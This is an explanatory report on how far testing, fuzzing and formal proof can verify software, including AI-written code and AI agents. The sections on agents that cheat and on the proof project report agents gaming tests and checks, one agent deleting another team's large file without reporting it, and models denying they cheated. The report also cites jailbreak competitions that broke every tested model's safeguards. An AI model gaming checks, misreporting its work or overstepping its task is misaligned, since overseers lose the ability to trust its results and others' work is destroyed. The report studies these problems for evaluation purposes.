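Whether testing can practically verify a safety integrity level (SIL) in IEC 61508 depends on the level and on how often the function is used. A SIL 4 function in rare use may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, and showing this takes 30,000 tests without a failure. A SIL 4 function in constant use may have at most 10^-8 failures per hour, and showing this takes about 34,000 years of failure-free operation. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard highly recommends statistical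 testing at SIL 4 while also stating that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

A million cars, each driven an hour a day, would accumulate the necessary 300 million hours in 300 days. But the manufacturer gets that evidence only after selling the cars, so the drivers are the testers, and each software update restarts the count.

### Predicting from a failure-free past

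The 95% in these calculations means that a program with a failure rate above the limit would have failed the tests at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this program's failure rate is below the limit. To get that probability, one has to start with a belief about the failure rate and update it using the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, did so for a program that has run for t hours without failing. They assumed that, before the run, every failure rate was equally believable. If the rate is λ failures per hour, the chance of t clean hours is e^(−λt), so after the run low rates become more believable than high ones in that proportion. Averaging over these updated beliefs, the chance of another s clean hours is

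t/(t + s).

When s = t, this probability is one half. A year without failures therefore justifies only 50% confidence in a second such year, and about 9% confidence in ten more. Someone who wants to be 99% sure of a year without failures needs to see 99 such years first.

The result depends heavily on the starting belief. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the decompression library has no faults, and that if it has one, it fails on 1% of files. After 1,000 clean tests, the developer should be 99.996% sure that the library is faultless. If the possible fault instead affects one file in a million, the same tests raise the developer's confidence from 50% to only 50.02%. Littlewood and Strigini's even starting belief suits someone who knows nothing else about the program. A developer who knows more, perhaps from the design or from a proof, can start from a different belief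 but has to justify it. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* calls the levels of reliability that anyone can scientifically justify "relatively modest".

### When the 3/n limit fails

The tests have to resemble real use. If half of the users' files are photographs but 2,900 of the 3,000 test files contain text, only the other 100 tests provide evidence about photographs, and they can't rule out a 3% failure rate on those files.

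The tests also have to be independent. Decompressing the same file 3,000 times counts as only one test, because the library does the same thing each time. An agent's output varies, so a tester can learn something by repeating a task, but only about how the agent performs on that task.

Testing gives less confidence about agents that work together, because they copy each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which means cheating to pass an automated check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and couldn't see teammates' work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat. Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents in ten teams, and in each team either everyone cheats or nobody does. If no agent cheats during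 the test, the company has only ten independent results, so the 95% upper limit on the cheating rate is 26% rather than 0.3%.

Finally, the 3/n bound assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only one in ten, a clean run of n tests bounds the true failure rate at about 30/n.

When an attacker chooses the inputs, test results no longer indicate how often the software will fail in use. Suppose the library fails only when a four-byte length field holds its largest possible value. A test that fills the field at random has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of hitting that value, so three million such tests would very likely all pass. An attacker will try it early, because programmers often forget to handle extreme values.

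Attackers can also try repeatedly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its AI model tests, includes competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In the November 2026 round, they broke the most resistant of 24 models in 0.3% of attempts. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 230 tries. An agent that reads bug reports from strangers might receive that many in a week.

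### Fuzzing and the oracle problem

Fuzzing searches for the inputs that an attacker would want. A typical fuzzer starts with a few valid files and changes some of their bytes at random. When a changed file makes the program run code that no earlier file reached, the fuzzer keeps that file and changes it further. Over millions of runs, the fuzzer reaches code that ordinary files seldom do.

The 3/n limit does not apply to the fuzzer's results because the fuzzer is biased toward unusual files. Even after a billion fuzzed files without a crash, users could still see three or more failures in a billion. How much confidence the clean run gives depends on which bugs the fuzzer could have found.

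*Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares two tools that Google runs on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Between April and September 2026, the fuzzer Fuzzilli found 37 vulnerabilities, and BigSleep, a system in which a language model reviews new code, found 45. The specific bugs overlapped by 25%. Comparing specific bugs tends to underestimate overlap, and Groß's dedicated experiments put it at roughly 60%. On either figure, a team using only one of the tools would have missed many of the vulnerabilities.

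Before Groß removed duplicates and reports that led to no fix, Fuzzilli was ahead by 178 to 95. Anyone who compares tools by the number of vulnerabilities they report should check how those vulnerabilities were counted.

A fuzzer also needs an oracle, which is some way to tell that the program has gone wrong. The difficulty of finding one is called the oracle problem. The simplest oracle is a crash. Developers can catch more memory errors with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it touches memory it should not. When Anthropic searched software for unknown vulnerabilities, it concentrated on memory errors because they can be detected this way. Logic errors are harder to detect because the program keeps running and returns a wrong answer.

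For the decompression library, the rule D(C(x)) = x provides an oracle. A fuzzer can compress any file, decompress the result and compare it with the original. But if the developers misread the file format and made the same mistake in both the compressor and the decompressor, every file will pass this test, while files compressed by other programs will come out garbled. Comparing the library with an independent decompressor would expose the mistake.

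In *Finding Bugs*, a programmer who writes as matklad (2026) describes using that kind of comparison on a bug in a Rust library for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The pattern `.abb|b` should match the whole of "zabb", but the library returned only the final "b". Another programmer's fuzzer had missed the bug because it had no oracle. A small new fuzzer found a different bug in that version and then this one. matklad already knew what to look for, and so calls this weak evidence for fuzzing. matklad's more general advice is that when a bug escapes a fuzzer, developers should first change the fuzzer so that it finds the bug, and only then fix the bug.

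Agents can help write oracles. Anthropic described an agent that reads the types, names and comments in existing code, infers what each function should do, and writes tests of those properties. However, its guesses are only as accurate as the comments, and a wrong guess either raises a false alarm or hides a fault.

### Four ways to find logic bugs

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of using language models to find bugs that don't cause a crash. The test set was 21 logic bugs that developers had already fixed in SQLite (a database), zstd and brotli (compression libraries), and image-png (which reads compressed images). The set is therefore similar to the report's small library.

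In one method, an agent reviews the code. In another, it writes an informal proof, an argument in ordinary language that the code follows its rules, and treats any step that fails as a possible bug. Symbolic execution runs the program on symbols instead of actual values to work out which inputs lead down each path. For fuzzing, the model writes the checks that determine whether an output is wrong.

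*Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) reports results for the model Mythos 5, with three runs of each method on each bug. When the researchers told the model which rule the code broke, informal proofs found all 21 bugs, review found 20, symbolic execution found 13 and fuzzing found 1. Without that hint, review found 11 and informal proofs found 8.

The hint more or less supplies the oracle, so the drop from 20 to 11 for review roughly measures how hard it is to know what counts as wrong. Fuzzing found only one bug even with the hint, so the difficulty there must have been reaching the right input or turning the rule into a working check.

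Fuzzing is more useful than Anthropic's results might suggest, because Anthropic chose bugs of a kind that fuzzers are bad at, in projects whose developers had already used fuzzers to remove many of the easier ones. In the V8 comparison, where memory errors counted, the fuzzer almost matched the language model. Attempts at formal proof have also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, which is another reason to keep looking after a fuzzing campaign finds none.

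Informal proofs may still miss some bugs, even though they found 21 out of 21. The miss rate of a check is the share of bad cases that it lets through. By the same formula as before, 21 successes allow a miss rate of up to 13%. That limit assumes the bugs were a random sample, which they were not, and Antipov adds that newer models remember some of the old bugs. Without hints, Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and Mythos 5.2 found 15, but some of that improvement may come from memory.

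Memory cannot explain how the previously unknown bugs were found. The proof method exposed more than a hundred errors in the part of the Linux kernel that checks whether small programs are safe to run inside it. One of them had been there since 2020 and let a local user gain extra privileges.

### Is code that passes its tests good enough?

For a coding agent, the oracle is usually the repository's own test suite. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, checked how well such tests predict the judgement of the code's maintainers. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects, with an automated grader that tests each proposed fix.

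Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years before. They would have merged only 68% of those, so METR treated a 68% merge rate as a perfect score. After this adjustment, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower on average with maintainers than with the automated grader. Roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

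Some patches were merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or did not fix the reported problem, even though they passed the tests. The grader seldom rejected acceptable patches. For 27 problems, maintainers reviewed patches that the grader had rejected, and they found an acceptable patch for only one problem.

The models METR tested date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and current ones may do better. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after comments. The exact share is therefore out of date, but the reason for the gap remains. A test covers the behaviour its author thought of, and a maintainer cares about more than that.

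More recent evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't give a comparable number. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes a benchmark that scores patches by maintainers' criteria. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest subset, and several stronger models have come out since. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, tested Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 on repairing six serious, complex vulnerabilities. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable paths, or added fragile code that passed the tests but left the root cause in place. A security patch like this is probably worse than one that obviously fails, because the team stops looking for the problem.

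Public tests also become less reliable over time. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called the benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its problems or solutions had entered training data. A model that has seen the answers can pass without the skill the test is meant to measure. A company gets better evidence from recent problems in its own repository, if the fixes are unpublished.

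### Agents that cheat

Unlike the decompression library, an agent can often detect that it is being tested, and it may be able to change the test. An automated grader would count the login repair as a success even if the agent had deleted the test or rewritten it to always pass.

Gray Swan measured how often agents cheat. For its December 2026 tracker, it ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). It counted an agent as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated the purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. One agent, asked to free space in a shared store of build files, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

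The table gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over the 25 scenarios. The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
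| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A company choosing an agent can rely on the difference between cheating rates of 0.8% and 50.9%, but hardly on the difference between 0.8% and 1.1%. An agent that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the other 24, would average exactly 0.8%. If the company's work resembled that one scenario, the relevant rate would be 20%. The 25 scenarios are also a small sample of the situations an agent can meet. Even an agent that cheated in none of them might cheat in up to 11% of other situations like them.

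Undetected cheating can badly inflate a pass rate. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every run. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% after excluding passes that relied on cheating, such as looking up published solutions. The strictest warning against cheating reduced the share of runs with cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

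Asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor substitute for reading the record of what it did. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reported that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five frontier models it tested cheating on cyber tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked.

### Results that do not carry over

An agent's results in one setting may not hold in another. In the networks of 256 agents that Vaid studied, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that had tested its agents only among honest neighbours would have measured the 2% rate. The effect can also persist after the setting changes. On a new problem, with no teammates' work to see, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose earlier record had been empty.

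The quality of honest work could vary in the same way. Suppose a coding agent completes 80% of a set of repairs when they are requested in ordinary bug reports, but only 50% of the same repairs when they are requested in a security review. A team that had tested it only on ordinary reports would wrongly expect it to complete 80% in security reviews too.

Running more tests with ordinary bug reports would make the estimate of the 80% more precise but would never reveal the 50%. To find such a gap, a tester has to vary the setting on purpose. For example, the company could give its coding agent the same repair twice, once as an ordinary bug report and once as part of a security review, and have an engineer grade both patches without knowing which is which.

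## What does a formal proof establish about a program?

Even after passing three million tests, the decompression library could still fail on one file in a million, and an attacker needs only one such file. A formal proof can rule out such files because it covers every input. The steps of a proof are the same for a large program as for a two-line function, but they are easiest to see in a small one.

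### Proving a two-line function

As the library decompresses a file, it writes the output into a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory. Before each write, it must calculate how many bytes will fit. In the C function below, `want` is the number of bytes the library has ready to write, `used` is the number already in the buffer, and `cap` is the buffer's capacity.

```c
uint32_t room(uint32_t want, uint32_t used, uint32_t cap) {
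    if (used + want <= cap) return want;
    return cap - used;
}
```

The first step is to write the specification. Let r be the number that the function returns. For all values with used ≤ cap, we need

used + r ≤ cap.

A function that always returned 0 would meet this requirement without writing anything, so the specification also requires r = want whenever used + want ≤ cap.

The second step is to model the program, which means describing mathematically what the code does. The model has to include the computer's arithmetic. The program uses 32-bit numbers, which run from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and a sum that exceeds the maximum starts again from 0.

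The third step is to prove that the model meets the specification, and here the attempt fails. Suppose the comparison in the first line succeeds and the function returns `want`. The prover must show that the true sum of `used` and `want` is at most `cap`, but the comparison used the computer's sum, which may have wrapped round. If `used` is 10, `cap` is 100 and `want` is 4,294,967,295, the computer's sum wraps to 9, and the function permits a write of four billion bytes into a 100-byte buffer. With those values of `used` and `cap`, only ten values of `want` cause the error, so a tester choosing `want` at random would hit one about once in 430 million tries.

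Changing the comparison to `want <= cap - used` fixes the bug. Because used ≤ cap, the subtraction can't go below zero, so cap − used is the space left. If `want` is no larger than that, the function returns `want`, which fits. Otherwise it returns cap − used, which fills the buffer exactly. The second requirement also holds, since any `want` that fits passes the comparison. This argument covers all 2^96 combinations of the three numbers, which would take about 2.5 trillion years to test at a billion a second.

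The last step is to have a computer check the argument. A proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq breaks the proof into elementary steps. Its kernel, a small program, then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of logical rules. The kernel would reject a proof that omitted the case where `want` is too big or treated the wrapped sum as the true one.

The theorem about `room` assumes that `used` ≤ `cap` when the function starts, so the code that calls it has to guarantee this. `used` starts at 0, which satisfies the assumption. Each write then adds `r` to `used`, and by the theorem the new total is still at most `cap`, so the assumption holds for the next write. This is a proof by induction, and it covers any number of writes. Proofs about large programs consist mostly of small theorems connected in this way, with the conclusion of one establishing the assumption of another.

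Real projects model code in much the same way. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes AI agents that copy functions from CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean. The copies use special addition and subtraction operations that wrap round as C's do. With ordinary whole-number arithmetic instead, a prover could "prove" the faulty version of `room` correct. To catch such modelling mistakes, the agents run each copy and Python itself on tens of thousands of inputs and compare the results before starting a proof.

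### Why the author of a proof need not be trusted

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some searching, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works, whether the answer came from a mathematician or a lucky guess.

This makes writing proofs unusually well suited to language models, which often produce convincing mistakes. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that if a model writes a nonsensical proof, the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026) describes using AI to complete a sizeable proof in Lean, a system Donaldson had never used before.

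Suppose the company's coding agent rewrites `room` to run faster and supplies a new proof. The engineer doesn't have to trust the agent or follow its code, but does need to confirm that the specification and the model haven't changed, and then run the checker. The proof doesn't cover properties outside the specification, such as speed or readability.

In 1997, George Necula turned this idea into a way of distributing software, called proof-carrying code. The recipient publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only its own memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program itself what must be true for it to obey the policy, then checks that the proof establishes this.

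The supplier has to find the proof, which is much harder than checking it, as the recipient does. If someone tampers with the program in transit, the recipient's computer derives a different statement to be proved, and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still passes, the altered program still obeys the policy. The recipient doesn't need to know who wrote the program, which is useful for a small library written by volunteers and perhaps more so for code written by an agent.

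### Four kinds of tool, from least effort to most

Many programmers get proofs every day without using a proof assistant, though they don't call them proofs. The tools below are listed in roughly increasing order of how much they can prove and how much work they require.

| Tool | What people supply | What it can prove | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type system | Types for the program's data | Simple properties of the whole program, each time it is compiled | Rejects some correct programs; can't express most requirements |
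| Model checker | A model with finitely many states, and a property | That no reachable state or sequence of states violates the property | The number of states |
| Automated verifier | A specification and hints inside the code | Detailed properties of real code | The solver may give up, or fail after a trivial edit |
| Proof assistant | A specification and the full argument | Anything for which someone can find a proof | Labour |

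A type system sorts data into kinds and rejects programs that mix them up. Rust's type system also stops ordinary code from using memory after releasing it. But C's types establish only that `room` returns a 32-bit number, not that the number fits in the buffer.

A model checker searches all the states that a model can reach. As a student, Donaldson ran one on a communication protocol, and it quickly found a sequence of steps that violated the specification. The search gets harder as systems grow because the number of states multiplies. A system of 30 on–off switches has about a billion states, and a system of 40 has about a trillion. Researchers have found many ways to shrink the search, but none works for every system.

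An automated verifier such as Dafny turns the code and its specification into logical formulas and passes them to a solver. A solver would settle `room` without help, but for a loop the programmer usually has to supply an invariant, a fact that stays true on every pass, such as used ≤ cap. Solvers can also be unpredictable. Donaldson describes proofs that stop working after someone renames a variable, and reports that engineers at Amazon Web Services had to delay deployments of a verified program because of such failures.

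A proof assistant lets its user make any argument that the logic allows, but until recently the user had to spell out nearly all of it by hand. Donaldson recalls someone teasing a student that one of their verification papers had almost as many co-authors as the program had lines of code.

### What seL4 cost

The usual measure of that labour is seL4, a microkernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. A microkernel is the innermost part of an operating system and controls what other programs can access. In *seL4*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report a machine-checked proof, completed in 2009, that the C code implements an abstract specification of the kernel. The proof therefore established that the C code responds to every request from a program in a way the specification allows, which is a much stronger guarantee than the absence of crashes.

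Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code and hardware were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind the kernel, says the verified part is 7,500 lines of C. According to its page *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel*, the group later extended the proof to the compiled code and also proved high-level security properties.

Building the kernel took about two person-years, and verifying it took about twenty. The proof and its supporting material came to 200,000 lines. Verifying curl's 176,000 lines at the same rate would take about 400 person-years. That may be an underestimate, because a study Donaldson cites suggests that the size of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement.

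The proof also needs more work when the program changes. When the seL4 team added one feature, a way for programs to pass on the right to reply to a message, updating the proof took about a person-year. Few companies would accept that much work for a product they change every week. Nearly all of them kept relying on testing, which was a reasonable choice.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, reported proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that AI has made finding and exploiting bugs so easy that the usual defences are no longer enough.

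In place of written specifications, the project used the fuzz tests each library already had in OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. A fuzz test includes a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. For the decompression library, the harness might decompress the bytes and discard the result. For 239 such harnesses, the project replaced the fuzzer's "no crash on the strings tried" with "no crash on any string up to 64 megabytes".

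In *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), software first compiles the library and the harness into a single program for RISC-V, a family of processor instructions with a fairly simple design. For C and C++ code, the build includes sanitizers, so memory errors count as crashes. The software then combines the program with formal models of a RISC-V processor and a Linux process, and generates this theorem: for every input smaller than 64 megabytes, the program finishes normally, without a memory error or a failed check, however the modelled operating system responds and wherever it places the program in memory. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

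Some harnesses also check that the library gives the right answer. One might compress its input, decompress the result, and stop with an error if the output differs from the original. A proof that this harness never fails is also a proof that D(C(x)) = x for every input x up to the limit, where C is compression and D is decompression. The number of possible inputs below 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits. No amount of fuzzing can test them all, so fuzzing can't give the guarantee that the proof does against an attacker who can choose any of them.

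The project targeted compiled code because a compiled program's behaviour depends only on the machine code and on the models of the processor and operating system. A proof about C source has to assume that the compiler translates it correctly, as the original seL4 proof did. A proof about the compiled program covers whatever the compiler produced, including any behaviour it added, and the same approach works for programs written in any language. RISC-V's simple design made the processor easier to model.

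The drawback of a formal proof is its length. A proof for a program of some 18,000 instructions takes about 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The total in the title of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof. Printed out, it would make a stack 450 metres high, which nobody will ever read or needs to read.

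### The bugs, and the temptation to cheat

A program with a bug cannot be proved correct, so Claude could not continue past a bug until it was fixed. Lim and colleagues report that the work exposed hundreds of bugs. Some appear only on inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers seldom try because large inputs slow each run. OpenNET mentions a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

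Claude repaired the code, the software generated a new theorem for the repaired program, and Claude then proved it. An agent could cheat by patching the library to reject every file, because such a library never crashes and the proof would be short. The kernel can't detect this, because the proof would be valid. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affected, and logged every patch for audit.

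A proof about a patched library also establishes nothing about the unpatched version. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic has published proofs for the programs that needed no changes, along with specifications for some that it couldn't prove. The patches may be more useful to many users than the proofs, since an error in C source code usually affects the library on every processor it runs on.

### What the 239 theorems leave out

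Each theorem covers only the calls that one harness makes, and other programs may use the library differently. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library that reads data from a stream. Its harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it, which is safe for every input. But the library limits each request to the size of the whole stream instead of the part not yet read, which is nearly the mistake `room` is meant to prevent. A program that reads 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream therefore goes 16 bytes past the end, even though it uses the library correctly and the theorem about the harness is true.

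The theorems also apply to single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in, running on a modelled RISC-V machine with a fixed amount of memory. The model does not cover hardware malfunctions. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and load them separately when a program starts. If a developer shipped the decompression library in a Windows photo viewer, the theorems would therefore be strong evidence about the library's code, but they would not cover the copy that customers run.

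Eight days after Anthropic's report, the security company Zellic published a first step toward closing that gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a Lean proof about a complete x86 program that uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. Zellic and its partner V12 had started the work in mid-September, and believe theirs is the first published proof of this kind.

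The code in glibc is much harder to reason about than the code in musl, the simpler C library in Anthropic's project. A plain C program with glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many different instructions before it reaches its own first line. The routine glibc used on Zellic's processor to compare two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, while musl's RISC-V version has 14 and 4.

Zellic's theorem covers every run from start to finish, provided that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine, the operating system doesn't refuse requests for memory, and nothing outside interferes with the program. It doesn't rule out a crash during start-up, before the program's own code begins. Zellic has verified one small program, compared with Anthropic's 239, so it has shown that x86 proofs are possible but not yet that they take little effort.

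### How far has the cost fallen?

The seL4 project took twenty person-years to verify one kernel, and the newer project proved 239 theorems in a few weeks, but the theorems differ in strength. The seL4 proof covers what the kernel does in response to every request, while most of the new theorems establish that a program doesn't crash when used in one particular way. The seL4 team also had to invent many of its tools, whereas Theorem supplied formal models of RISC-V and Linux for the newer project.

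Even so, the cost has fallen a lot, and other projects confirm it. OpenNET reports that Anthropic also used Claude to prove that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, follows the format's published standard. This proof covers correct behaviour and not just the absence of crashes, so it is much closer to what the seL4 team proved. In August 2026, *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* reported 22 theorems about parts of liblzma, a widely used decompression library. People kept control of the models and specifications while agents wrote the proofs. The work on `lzma_decode` alone took 1,595 sessions.

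Agents may change how proofs are maintained even more than how they are first written. An agent can rework a proof each time the code changes, using computing time instead of a year of a specialist's work. A project that releases every week could then keep its proofs up to date, as long as its specifications change more slowly than its code.

### Software that is still expensive to prove

Programs whose parts run at the same time are the standard hard case for formal proof, because a proof must hold for every order in which their steps can interleave. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 orders, and with a hundred steps each, the number of orders has 59 digits. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) identifies two things that make real software hard to verify, concurrency and shared memory that programs can change, and finds that benchmarks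 for AI provers have mostly left both out. So high scores on those benchmarks are weak evidence that an agent could verify a database or a web server.

Libraries that keep state between calls are also harder to verify than the fuzz-test theorems suggest. Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with one that makes every legal sequence of calls, so that a proof would cover every program that uses the library properly. The prover must then handle sequences of any length and whatever the earlier calls left in memory. The team has built such harnesses for 29 libraries and released them as challenges.

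Other programs have no specification to prove them against. Python has a manual, but in unusual cases "Python" means whatever CPython does. By November 2026, the agents that Andrews and Zhang directed had written 613,318 lines of Lean, and 16% of CPython had been through copying, testing, proof and review by a second agent. The work led to 418 bug reports, about 55 of them for faults that let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. But someone has to decide what CPython should have done before calling something a bug.

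Anthropic had a model write a new interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that the interpreter follows a formal description of the language's behaviour. The proof didn't establish that the description matched Python. Only testing could check that, so the project ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and an existing one. The results matched in 99.95% of cases, and the differences were known oddities.

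Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs get easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. Their employer sells help with specifications and models, but the evidence above supports their conclusion. The decompression library has a published file format and a rule that fits in one line. A payroll system is harder to specify because its requirements come from tax law, union agreements and one accountant's working practices.

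### Why nobody has proved that a language model behaves well

A language model is also a program. It turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them in a fixed pattern, and turns the results into probabilities for the next piece of text. Researchers could in principle prove theorems about that calculation, and they have proved some about smaller neural networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues checked properties of experimental networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network took five numbers, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and had 300 artificial neurons. The researchers could state precisely which advice a network must never give in a certain range of positions and speeds, and prove that it never gave that advice.

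This doesn't carry over to the model behind a coding agent, partly because the model has many billions of adjustable numbers. Even if proofs were easy to produce, somebody would still have to write the theorem. "The agent never does anything the engineer would object to" depends on what the engineer wants and on facts about the company, so it isn't a statement about text or numbers. Deleting a test may be sabotage in one repository and overdue cleanup in another, even if the agent reads the same words in both.

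A second model could define good behaviour, but a proof would then guarantee only that the agent avoids actions the second model scores as harmful. The theorem might be that the agent never takes an action with a harm score above 0.5. That is precise enough for a mathematician to work on, but the second model also makes mistakes, so the agent could still take harmful actions that the model scores too low.

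A theorem about failure rates runs into the same difficulty, because proving that an agent gets fewer than one task in a thousand wrong requires formal definitions of "wrong" and of the mix of tasks. Testers can ask people to judge the results instead of formally defining "wrong", as METR did with maintainers, but human judgment can't replace that definition in a proof.

Narrower statements are easier to write, but many are false for present models. For example, a company might want a proof that no text from a stranger can make the agent break its safeguards. In Gray Swan's November 2026 competition, people broke the safeguards of all 24 models at least occasionally, so no such proof can exist for those models. The statements engineers can hope to prove about an agent concern the ordinary code around the model, such as a rule that nothing reaches the repository's main branch without an engineer's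 approval.

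## How can a proved program still fail?

The decompression library can crash in a customer's photo viewer even if a formal proof about it is correct. The proof establishes that a model of the program meets a specification. The program can still fail if the specification omits something important, if the model differs from the program, or if the software that runs the program or checks the proof has a fault. Each of these has happened in real projects.

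### When the specification is wrong

Engineers increasingly ask language models to translate requirements from English into formal statements. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. The researchers took a correct step of algebra, "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 45", and changed the 45 to 51. A faithful translation of the altered step would be a false statement. Kimina, a model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, correctly made x a real number when it translated the original step. But in the altered step, it made x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and in logic "if A then B" is true whenever A is impossible, just as every passenger on an empty bus has a ticket. Kimina's translation could therefore be proved, even though the altered step was false.

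Cornish and colleagues call this "silent correction". Their benchmark pairs 12,784 correct reasoning steps with copies that contain a deliberate error. A translator turns both versions into Lean, and a separate program tries to prove or refute each result. If the version with the error can be proved, the translation is almost certainly unfaithful. All four specialised translators often produced such translations, and Goedel, which handled correct steps best, generally produced the most. A likely cause is that they are trained to produce Lean that can be proved. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, produced unfaithful translations of this kind much less often.

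Error messages from the compiler can have the same effect. In a trial of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks students' proofs, experts found unfaithful translations of 22 out of 117 incorrect steps, but only 18 out of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases the student had made a slip, such as multiplying two matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean won't compile a statement like that, so the system revised its translation until the slip disappeared.

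A statement that compiles may still be wrong. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had several systems translate 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They accepted a translation if it compiled and two language models judged it faithful. For the two newest systems, they used only one model as judge.

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
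|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 agent with search, a drafting tool and compiler feedback | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the agent's 67 rejected translations were wrong. One textbook statement was that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Lean's mathematics library assigns every matrix an inverse, using the zero matrix where no actual inverse exists. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the translated conditions but doesn't contain the identity.

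The two newest models probably do better than 83%. When Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 translations that the judge had rejected, they classed only four as translation errors and attributed most of the other rejections to mistakes by the judge. Opus was partly reviewing its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Still, for textbook mathematics, the gap between how many translations compile and how many are correct seems to have shrunk a lot.

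As translators improve, a larger share of a judge's rejections are false alarms. Suppose a judge misses 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones. If 30% of translations are wrong, 79% of the judge's rejections are real errors. If only 1% are wrong, 8% of its rejections are real errors, and an engineer who investigates them will mostly find correct translations.

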